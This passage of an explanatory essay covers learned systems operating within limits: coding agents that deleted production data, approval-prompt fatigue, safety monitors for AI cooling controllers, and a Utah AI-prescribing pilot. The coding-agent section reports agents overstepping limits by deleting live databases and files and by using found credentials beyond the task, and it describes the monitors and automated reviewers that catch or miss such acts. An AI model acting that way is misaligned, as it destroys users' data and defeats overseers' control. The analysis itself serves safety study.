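It is hard to tell whether models do well on a task because its answers can be checked or because they have practised it, since automatic checking makes practice easier to provide. A company can generate a million games or theorems and reward the successes automatically, but it can't do this for well-judged charts. A test that separated the two explanations would need a checkable task that no developer had trained for. ARC-AGI-3 in March came closest, and the models' failure on it suggests that practice matters more than checkability.

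However, that failure was partly due to the test setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July with software that discarded its reasoning after every move. OpenAI reported that the model scored above Opus 5's 30.2% when its reasoning was retained. Running the March models with memory features on the private games would show how much of their failure came from forgetting.

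An experiment has isolated only one of the explanations, the effect of the setup. On the same set of games and at the same maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 98.6% with the adapted version. Epoch's test included no such comparison, so better software around the model might also reduce some of the faults found there.

The remaining possible explanation is that nobody had written down what good work looks like. This could explain the cluttered graphic, because Epoch's designers know style rules that examples only imply. It explains the pilot experiment poorly, since nobody needs a house rule to see that a run cut off too early reveals little about a model's ability. Epoch could test this explanation by giving models its grading points before they start. If the scores rose close to 100%, the missing standard would have been the main obstacle. But once the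 points were written down, developers could also train on them, and a later high score might then reflect practice, as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 might.

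## Coding agents that deleted live data

Epoch AI's staff could reject a cluttered chart before anyone published it, but a mistake by a program with access to a company's servers can take effect at once. A *coding agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, write code and run commands. PocketOS is a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers rely on. Three later reports in 2026 also blamed agents for deleting data, though in one case the owner's investigation found that no AI was involved.

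### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service used to test changes. When it found a login credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

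To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command volumeDelete and the volume's ID, and Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The deletion also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

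Tom Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used a key to Amazon's cloud service, then looked for the backups and deleted those too. The two first-hand accounts, Crane's and Railway's own statement (Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), contradict this. Both say the agent found a Railway token on the customer's machine, and both print the same single command.

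Crane and Railway disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane writes that every token is "effectively root", meaning that it gives full control. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access and explains that this token had the broadest, covering the whole account, because the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation supports Abdelwahab by describing a project token that works in one environment of one project.

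But the narrower tokens mainly limit where a program can act, and Crane also wanted to limit what it can do. In dimau's forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer asked for a read-only token, and the accepted answer was that Railway had none. The web addresses probably belonged to the production environment, so a token confined to production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

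Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the request had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, but does not say which copy Railway used. The lasting harm was therefore about three days of disruption, during which PocketOS's customers did not have their recent bookings.

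Railway already knew that such requests took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another forum thread, a customer reported losing a volume on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that volumeDelete was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the company's dashboard.

Crane is the only source for several details, including the purpose of the token, the mismatched credential, the nine seconds and the agent's "confession". When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That fits the facts, but a language model writes such an explanation the same way it writes any other answer, so it is weak evidence of what caused the error. The reply also quoted a rule against destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions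 of code, but the deletion was a web request, so the rule did not literally cover it. Crane concludes that written instructions can advise a model but can't stop it.

### Three later reports

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes how a coding agent erased the live database of a personal web project in July. The developer had given the agent, Claude Opus 5, direct access to the database and let it run commands. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure consistent with a program's code. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma can build one of them in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from outdated files, which lacked two of the tables.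 The developer recovered some of the data from backups and other sources.

In September an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reportedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took the figures from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which look like folders in Windows but point to files stored elsewhere. Deleting a junction should remove only the pointer, but the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to. It also damaged the project's Git repository, so the earlier versions were lost as well.

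The deletion reported in October should not count as an agent's error. On 14 October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a story from the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources said that a production company had let an AI agent into a server, where it deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge*, a reality series. The broadcaster TV4 confirmed only a technical failure. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. The programme director blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again and the premiere moved to 2027.

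TV4 commissioned the series, so it was not a neutral investigator, but its finding is attributed to a named spokesperson, unlike the claim about AI. If TV4 is right, a person with access to the only working copy caused the same kind of loss as the agents.

| | PocketOS (April) | Web project (July) | Options software (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent misjudged | Which environment the volume served | Whether the database was disposable | Where the folder links led |
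| Access that turned the mistake into a loss | A token for the whole account and immediate deletion | Full rights on the live database | Permission to delete files outside the test folder |
| Recovery | Data recovered | Partial | Version history lost |
| Source | Founder and hosting company | Developer's Reddit post | Developer's deleted Reddit post |

These are unmodelled nuances, like the bakery's market Thursdays. Unlike the bakery's model, a coding agent can look for the missing detail. An agent could have checked which environment the volume belonged to, or listed which folders were links. With a project token, one request to Railway returns the token's project and environment.

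Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes, where an agent misunderstands what an action will affect, from overeager behaviour, where it goes beyond what the user would approve. PocketOS's agent apparently misjudged what the volume was for, and it was also overeager in using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case that began similarly, when an agent hit a login error and started searching files for other tokens.

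### Error rate and size of loss

A better model would make such mistakes less often, but with heavy use even rare errors happen regularly. If a company runs 2,000 agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 ends in a destructive error, it should expect 2,000 / 100,000 = 0.02 errors a day, or one every 50 days on average. A model ten times as reliable would lengthen that interval to 500 days. If the company then runs ten times as many sessions because the agent is so useful, the interval returns to 50 days.

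Confirming such a low rate takes a very large test, as it does for rare faults at school buses. The company would need about 300,000 sessions without an error, which is 150 days' worth. The vendor may well have released another model by then.

Expected loss is the number of errors multiplied by the cost of each one, so a company can also reduce it by lowering the cost of each error. The next table uses invented figures of 7.3 errors a year, $200,000 per error when data is lost for good and $1,000 per error when someone can restore it quickly.

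| | Errors a year | Average cost of an error | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.3 | $200,000 | $1,460,000 |
| Model ten times as reliable | 0.73 | $200,000 | $146,000 |
| Every deletion reversible | 7.3 | $1,000 | $7,300 |
| Restoring fails one time in 20 | 7.3 | $10,950 | $80,000 |

In the last row, the rare failures account for over 90% of the loss, so a company that depends on backups has good reason to practise restoring from them. TV4's failed backup is an example.

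### Permissions, separate copies and delayed deletion

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They applied it to both people and programs, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it doesn't depend on whether a program has bad intentions. The agent could not have used a token that only allowed changes to web addresses to delete PocketOS's database.

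Least privilege has to cover everything an agent can read, including passwords and tokens left on the disk. The developers may have thought the PocketOS agent worked only in staging, but a readable file gave it access to production. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when they are denied permission. Refusing one request therefore achieves little if the agent can read a file containing a more powerful credential.

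Separating test and live environments protects live data only if the agent can't reach that data from the test environment. In July, a test database with its own password would have protected the live database, provided the agent couldn't get the live password. In September, the test environment was in a separate folder, but it contained links to the live files. Copying those files instead would have used more disk space but limited the deletion to the test folder.

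Short-lived credentials limit how long a forgotten key works. If someone needs a token for one hour a month and it expires after that hour, an agent that finds it at a random moment has about a 1 in 720 chance of being able to use it. Abdelwahab recommends a newer connection for AI tools that issues short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk and offers a fixed list of operations. Expiry does not prevent errors while a token is valid, and an agent can still run a permitted operation on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent using this connection cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

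Delaying deletion makes the mistake reversible. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any volume deletion, including those requested by a program. Abdelwahab published a simplified version of the code, which marks the volume with the time its deletion is due and leaves the data in place until then. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so 48 hours would have been ample. A delay helps much less if nobody notices the loss in time, for instance when an agent deletes a table that the company uses only once a quarter.

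The delay also covers only the operation it was built for. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer erased data with a command inside the database, which left the volume in place. The customer cited Railway's post about PocketOS and asked for similar help. Respondents explained that the case lacked those safeguards and that nothing could be done without a backup.

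A backup protects against this if the agent has no permission to change it. The September project kept its version history next to the files, and the agent damaged both. A copy on another server would have survived unless the agent's credentials also let it overwrite that copy.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Many coding tools ask the user to approve each command before it runs. It is unclear from Crane's account whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the request at PocketOS. Without that pause, a person watching could hardly have intervened in nine seconds. In September, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, so a developer who reacted within ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700.

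Anthropic's engineering post reported that people accept 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself mean that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of prompts, which is more than real users do.

Planting a dangerous command is a better test of whether people read approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop reading prompts after accepting many of them. Nurses and doctors face a similar problem with sepsis alerts.

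Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, a feature in which a second AI model reviews each risky action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work.

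Smaller studies of other tools support the general finding. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants reported choosing "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This could be because the reviewers became less careful or because the code improved.

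Even a careful reader may learn little from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in working products show only the raw command. The July command contained the word "diff", which programmers associate with harmless comparisons. The PocketOS request contained the word "delete" but identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits.

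A prompt could instead state that the command will erase the database customers are using, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user could undo it. Users pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of commands. Approving a plan would not have protected PocketOS, though, because the agent turned to deletion partway through the task.

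The automated reviewer let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. When it missed one, it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly permit overwriting its history. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves.

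### What tight permissions cost

The usual objection to these limits is that an agent is valuable because it can work unattended, and loses much of that value if it keeps stopping for permission. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that asking before every command is safe but gets in the way of long tasks. Smith quotes Archit Lohokare, head of the security company AppViewX, who says that people who build agents tend to grant broad access at the start so that the agent won't stall later. A *sandbox*, a sealed-off area that keeps an agent from damaging anything outside it, has a similar drawback, because someone has to configure each new tool and network connection.

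Evidence on productivity gives the objection some support. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted auto mode, people who used it completed about 25% more code changes. But those people chose the feature, so they may already have been the busier developers, and the number of code changes is a rough measure of useful work.

If prompts in the earlier example take one minute per session and a developer's minute costs $1, the company's 730,000 sessions a year cost it $730,000 in developers' time. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the destructive errors, as the paid testers did, they prevent about $199,000 of the $1,460,000 in losses, so the prompts cost far more than they save.

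If the tool instead interrupts only for permanent changes to live data, perhaps one session in 100 will raise a prompt, at a total cost of $7,300. Even if reviewers catch only 17%, as testers did early in a session, they prevent about $248,000 of losses. This assumes that the tool can tell which data is live, which the agents failed to do. Developers can help by labelling live databases in a way that the tool, and not just the agent, can read.

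Some engineers already divide their work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all of his own coding but reviews each step when the work affects other teams.

Other limits hardly slow an agent down. With delayed deletion, the agent can continue immediately, though unwanted data stays in storage for two more days. Permissions can also be narrow without causing many interruptions. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applied only within a boundary, such as one folder or one company's email addresses. Participants granted these lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts, and each grant covered less.

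Being able to undo an action does not help when the mistake is revealing information. Anthropic describes a session in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, deleting it an hour later could not have recalled any copies people had already made. An agent that handles confidential files therefore needs limits, set before it starts work, on where it can send them.

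## Data-centre cooling controlled by a learned model within fixed limits

Limits are easiest to set when people can measure the danger, as they can in a data centre. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and they may shut down or fail if the air around them gets too hot. Fans, pumps and chillers (large refrigeration machines) carry the heat away. Cooling takes about 30% to 40% of the energy in a typical data centre, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In 2018 Google announced that a learned model was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, within limits that the local control system also enforced.

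### Google's five-minute cycle

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, started with a model that only recommended cooling settings. Operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the load over more machines, but carrying out its recommendations took too much of their time. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced it.

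Every five minutes, the controller collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The controller discards combinations that break its safety limits, picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it from the cloud to the data centre. The local control system checks those settings against its own limits before applying them.

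Gamble and Gao list eight safety measures, some of which apply before any setting changes. The controller estimates the uncertainty of its predictions and drops low-confidence actions. It then checks the remaining actions against limits the site's operators have set. The local check repeats the limit check on separate equipment, so a fault in the cloud software alone should not push the plant past its limits.

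While the settings are in force, the cloud software and the plant stay in constant contact, and monitoring continues. If the controller breaks a limit, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state. The switch is gradual because a sudden change in the equipment could itself cause problems. The hand-written rules that run most industrial plants remain as a backup, and operators can return to them at any time.

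The system initially used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the sites had used before AI control, and around 30% less nine months later. Because the comparison is with an earlier period, changes in equipment or workload may account for some of the gain. Outsiders also have little to check these figures against. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers criticised Google's earlier claim, a 40% cut in cooling energy from the 2016 system, for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Google did publish details of a different controller, which managed temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, 2018).

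Cutting the energy used for cooling by 30% reduces a site's total electricity use by much less. Google reports that in 2025 its data centres used 9 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every 100 units of computing. Even if cooling accounted for all 9, a further 30% cut would save 2.7 units out of 109, or 2.5%. The industry average is 52 units of overhead. If cooling takes 40 of them, the same cut saves 12 units out of 152, or about 8%.

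### Alternating days at two sites

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues later ran a better-documented test, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Working with Trane, which supplies building controls, they adapted Google's method to a university's chiller plant and to a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from data which actions bring the most reward, and here the reward was low energy use.

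The learned controller and Trane's hand-written rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months, so both operated under similar weather and demand. The team excluded data from the first two hours after each changeover, when the previous controller's settings could still affect the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so the savings over an average plant might be larger.

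Each decision began with about 100,000 candidate combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. The controller had to respect 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings that would follow. Software can enforce the limits on settings simply by rejecting any value outside the range. Enforcing the limits on sensor readings required predicting those readings, which Luo and colleagues did using ten neural networks with different random starts.

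The more the networks disagreed, the further the controller kept from the limit. It added one standard deviation of their predictions to the average and rejected the action if the total exceeded the limit. With a limit of 45°F (7.2°C) on the supply water, an action with an average prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 0.4°F would pass, because the total is 44.6°F. An action with an average of 43.9°F and a standard deviation of 1.3°F would fail, because the total is 45.2°F, even though the expected temperature is lower. This margin helps only when unfamiliar conditions make the networks disagree, and ten networks trained on the same records can all make the same error.

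The plant returned to Trane's rules if every candidate was ruled out, if the learned controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, or if either company became uncomfortable with the controller's choices. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip a switch to re-enable the learned controller.

### Records in which nothing varied

Trane's rules had kept many settings the same throughout the old data, so a network could predict energy use from the weather and the load alone. Its error on that data was low, but it could not tell a good setting from a bad one. Luo and colleagues therefore tested whether the predictions responded correctly to changes. For example, a model should predict that two chillers use more power than one at a low cooling load and less at a high load.

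They also stopped training on the old records, which held about ten times as much data, and used only data from days when the learned controller was running. The controller deliberately tried a promising but uncertain action in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day, which supplied the missing variety. Tight limits reduce that variety. A controller that is not allowed to raise a water temperature above 45°F collects no evidence about what happens at 47°F, so a good record inside narrow limits gives little support for widening them.

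The plants also changed during use. Dirt and mineral deposits slowly reduce a chiller's efficiency, and cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensors drift until somebody recalibrates them. These are concept shifts, in the terms used for the bakery, because the same readings and settings now lead to a different result. Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day to keep up with these changes.

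In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get the permitted 45°F in the pipe. This was right if the pipe's sensor was accurate, but if that sensor was reading 2°F low, the water was at 47°F and every check that used the sensor would still have passed.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

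Returning to hand-written rules is an example of the *Simplex architecture*, a general design that Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) explains that it combines a simple controller, for safety, with a complex one, for its features. The complex controller performs better but is hard to verify, while engineers understand the simple one thoroughly. A monitor lets the complex controller run and switches to the simple one when safety is at risk.

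Sha illustrates the idea with a program that sorts a list. A fast, unproven routine sorts it first, and a short check looks for items out of order. If it finds any, a slow routine that has been proved correct sorts the list again. The final list is right whatever the fast routine does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a human did the fast sorting. In the slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo stresses that the reliability comes from the simple core. Adding more complex versions of the program can raise or lower reliability, depending on how they are connected.

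Cooling differs from sorting because control decisions can't be redone after a server has overheated. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller while that controller still has time to prevent overheating.

Aviation engineers call this kind of protection *run-time assurance*. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system continually calculates whether the aircraft could still pull up in time. If the pilot, who is the complex controller in this case, has not reacted by the last safe moment, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. Acting late avoids interrupting pilots needlessly, but it leaves less room for error in the aircraft's position or its map of the terrain.

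*Shielding* leaves the learned model in charge of the plant but compares each action it proposes with a set of safe ones, and blocks or replaces any outside that set. Google's local check does this for settings outside the operators' limits. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a version that uses the physics of heat to keep a learned cooling controller within safe limits, including while it explores new actions.

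Luo and colleagues could guarantee the 59 limits on settings, whatever the networks predicted. For the 24 limits on later readings, they could rely only on the networks' own forecasts and on a return to Trane's rules once a reading had gone too far past its limit. A shield based on a physical model gives a more independent check, provided the model still describes the building correctly.

### When control has to pass

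Take a server room where the air must stay at or below 27°C. The temperature can rise by at most 0.3°C a minute, and the fallback controller needs five minutes to stop the rise. The monitor must therefore hand over at

27 − 0.3 × 5 = 25.5°C.

This assumes a perfect sensor that the monitor reads continuously. If the monitor reads it once a minute, the air can warm by another 0.3°C before the next reading, so the handover point drops to 25.2°C. If the sensor may also read 0.5°C too low, it drops to 24.7°C. With the same sensor error, a monitor that read the sensor only once per five-minute control cycle would have to hand over at 23.5°C.

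A shield would use the same figures to choose between actions. Suppose the air is at 24.8°C and the learned model can run the fans at three speeds for the next five minutes:

| Fan speed | Fastest possible rise | Highest temperature after five minutes | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3°C a minute | 26.3°C | No |
| 60% | 0.1°C a minute | 25.3°C | Yes |
| 80% | None | 24.8°C | Yes |

The shield blocks the lowest speed, 40%, because it could let the air warm past 25.5°C, and above that temperature the fallback might act too late. The model can still choose 60%, which uses less energy than 80%. A Simplex monitor without a shield would let the model try 40% and might have to take control of the plant after just over two minutes.

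This calculation doesn't depend on how the learned model works. Even if the model had been trained on data from the wrong building, the air would stay below 27°C as long as the other assumptions held. Engineers can test those assumptions by warming a room under supervision, but they can't test a large neural network on every combination of readings.

### When the assumptions fail

The assumptions come from past conditions too, and new ones can break them. The next table keeps the handover at 25.5°C, reads the sensor continuously and changes the room:

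| What changed | Highest temperature reached |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.0°C |
| New servers heat the air by 0.6°C a minute | 28.5°C |
| The sensor reads 1°C too low | 28.0°C |
| The fallback takes 12 minutes | 29.1°C |
| All three | 33.7°C |

In the last row, the air ends up 6.7°C over the limit, more than the three separate excesses combined (4.6°C), because the faster rise continues through the longer delay. A heatwave, a power dip or a set of new servers could affect several assumptions at once.

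Newer AI servers make the maximum rise harder to set because they draw much more power and a training job can raise the load within seconds. Phaidra, which sells learned control for liquid-cooled servers, reports on its *Liquid Cooling Agent* page that its product cut temperature spikes during such jumps from 5–6°C to about 1°C. The figures are for liquid cooling, so they do not transfer directly to the room in the example, but a margin of 1.5°C would be far too small for a spike of 5°C.

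They also raise doubts about the fallback. Phaidra compared its product with well-tuned *PID controllers*, which adjust a fan or valve according to the size, duration and speed of change of the temperature error. A designer might choose a PID controller as the simple, trusted fallback. If the learned controller handles sudden loads so much better, switching to the PID controller during one could make the temperature spike worse. The handover point would then have to allow for the fallback's own spike, or the fallback would have to use a cruder method. Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, reports that Vigilent, which has sold learned cooling control since 2008, has its system return to full cooling if anything goes wrong. Vigilent says its product has never caused an outage.

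Ordinary controllers also make mistakes. In Luo and colleagues' trial, Trane's rules sometimes broke the limits written for the learned controller, in some cases because those limits were too tight. Zhan and colleagues saw a PID controller swing its fans and valves abruptly for a short period in a working data centre.

A fallback that rarely runs may have unnoticed faults. Luo and colleagues' trial avoided this by accident, because Trane's rules ran each plant every other day. An operator could get some of the same benefit by running the fallback one day in fourteen. At a site where the learned controller saves 13%, this would reduce the average saving to about 12% and provide a fresh comparison between the two controllers.

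Uptime Institute (2026), a firm that advises data-centre operators, warns that staff who only supervise automated systems may also lose their skill at diagnosing faults, although it says there is little direct research on this in data centres. Human override, the last of Google's eight measures, depends on somebody recognising the problem and knowing what to do.

### Learned cooling in 2025 and 2026

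Zhan and colleagues ran the most detailed recent trial, in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. Their controller learned entirely from the site's records, without a simulator. The operator first let it run four of the 11 cooling units in a server room, then six, then all of them. In one room, the cooling units' energy use relative to the servers' fell by 14% when the controller ran four units and by 20% when it ran all of them. Across the two rooms in the trial, savings ranged from 14% to 21%.

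This comparison is weaker than the one using alternating days because the ordinary controller's results came from May, while the 20% figure came from late October and early November. The measure also covers only the cooling units inside the rooms, not the chillers. The learned controller slowed the units' fans and opened their cold-water valves slightly wider, which may have shifted some of the cooling work to the chillers, though Zhan and colleagues expect that effect to be small.

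No temperature violations were found in over 2,000 hours. At 95% confidence, that record is still compatible with a rate as high as about one violation every four weeks. On a small test rig with a stricter limit, two more aggressive learned controllers used less energy but let the air get too warm. The winning controller's training goal included a penalty for high temperatures, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

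Trials on physical hardware or at working sites are still unusual. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control from their abstracts. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation, and five used physical hardware or a working site. The reported savings overlap too widely to show which method is best. One earlier review found savings of 2% to 89% for machine learning. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve.

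Suppliers have been quicker to offer AI features than buyers have been to adopt them. In a June 2026 survey by Uptime Institute (2026), 37% of suppliers offered such features, and cooling was among the leading uses. Phaidra is extending its controller across the liquid-cooled data centres of the cloud company CoreWeave. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports another joint project, with a trial due to start in July.

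The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that only 31% of operators would let a suitably trained AI system choose settings such as cooling temperatures within pre-defined ranges. The figure was 35% in 2025, a difference small enough to be chance. By contrast, 71% would trust AI to analyse sensor data or rank alarms. Donnellan and colleagues add that the few organisations with experience rarely publish it, for fear of helping competitors, so others have little evidence that might change their minds.

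Developers have responded by introducing learned controllers more gradually. *LC-Opt* (2025) sets out a plan that starts in simulation and moves to a small physical rig. The controller then runs in "shadow mode" at a real site, where it receives live data and logs its choices without applying them. This is safe, but it cannot show how the plant would have responded to those choices. In the plan's next stage, the controller runs a less critical part of the plant under supervision. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes testing actions in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the site, before the real equipment carries them out.

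### The price of caution

Gamble and Gao say that Google deliberately kept its controller within a narrow range and accepted smaller savings. A rough calculation suggests why an operator might do the same. A site with one megawatt of servers that uses 300 kilowatts for cooling would pay about $263,000 a year for that cooling at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If wide limits would save 13% and cautious ones 9%, the operator would give up about $10,500 a year by choosing the cautious limits.

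Donnellan and colleagues found that 19% of operators who had suffered a significant outage put the cost of their worst one at over $1 million. If overheating would cause a $1 million outage at this site, the wider limits save money overall only if they raise its annual probability by less than about one percentage point. No trial has come close to measuring a risk that small, and the one in China covered 2,000 hours, which is less than three months.

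Better equipment can recover some of the loss without extra risk. In the worked example, a fallback that acts in two minutes instead of five raises the handover point from 25.5°C to 26.4°C. If each degree of extra cooling uses 3% of the cooling energy, running the room 0.9°C warmer saves about $7,000 a year. More accurate sensors also raise the handover point, because they reduce the allowance for error.

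Unnecessary handovers do little harm here, whereas a robotaxi that stops unnecessarily can block an ambulance. If the monitor returned the plant to ordinary control for eight hours once a week, the site would lose about 5% of its savings, but the servers would stay cool.

### Hazards that nobody has written down

Temperature suits this method unusually well because it has an agreed maximum, sensors can measure it, and in most rooms it changes slowly enough for another controller to act. Even so, Luo and colleagues found that writing down the limits was one of the hardest parts of the work. Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they could not list every unacceptable situation in advance, and they had never needed to express their knowledge as inequalities.

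Some of the limits they listed conflicted, so no action satisfied all of them and the plant returned to Trane's rules. Other limits stopped the learned controller from doing things that Trane's rules did routinely, and the companies had to work together to relax them.

A missing rule is harder to notice. The learned controller often saved energy by making the cooling towers work harder, which eased the load on the chillers. One of the two sites had apartments. Noise from the towers could have kept residents awake while the controller met all 83 limits and reported a saving, because neither its goal nor its limits covered noise. Noise was an unmodelled nuance, like the vase in the robot's path.

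Noise can be measured, so the operator could install a meter and add a limit after the first complaint. Water use can be limited in the same way. Cooling towers evaporate water, which may be scarce locally, yet none of the 28 control studies that Ullah and colleagues examined accounted for the amount withdrawn. A controller that minimises only energy would use any amount of extra water if doing so saved one more kilowatt-hour. With a water meter and a daily maximum, the local system could prevent this.

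Other hazards can't be measured this way. No sensor could have shown PocketOS's coding agent how much the company's customers needed the database the agent was about to delete. A shield can block the delete command outright, but it needs other information to distinguish a disposable copy from the only one.

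## A state pilot that lets AI prescribe from a short list

The cooling controllers could choose only settings within a fixed range. In October 2026 Utah began to test a similar limit in medicine, with an AI system that can prescribe only drugs on a short list. New York-based Nolla Health runs the one-year pilot, in which its Nolla Derm app assesses a patient's acne and issues a new prescription. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla says no US state regulator had previously authorised an AI to start a treatment.

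### Who can use it and what it may prescribe

Practising medicine in Utah normally requires a licence. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax such a rule for one company if the agency that enforces it agrees. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months from the day the product becomes available. It covers only the services in Nolla's proposal and states that it is not an endorsement. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output.

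Patients must be at least 18 and have mild to moderate acne. They answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, which takes 10 to 15 minutes. The app then calculates a severity score (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

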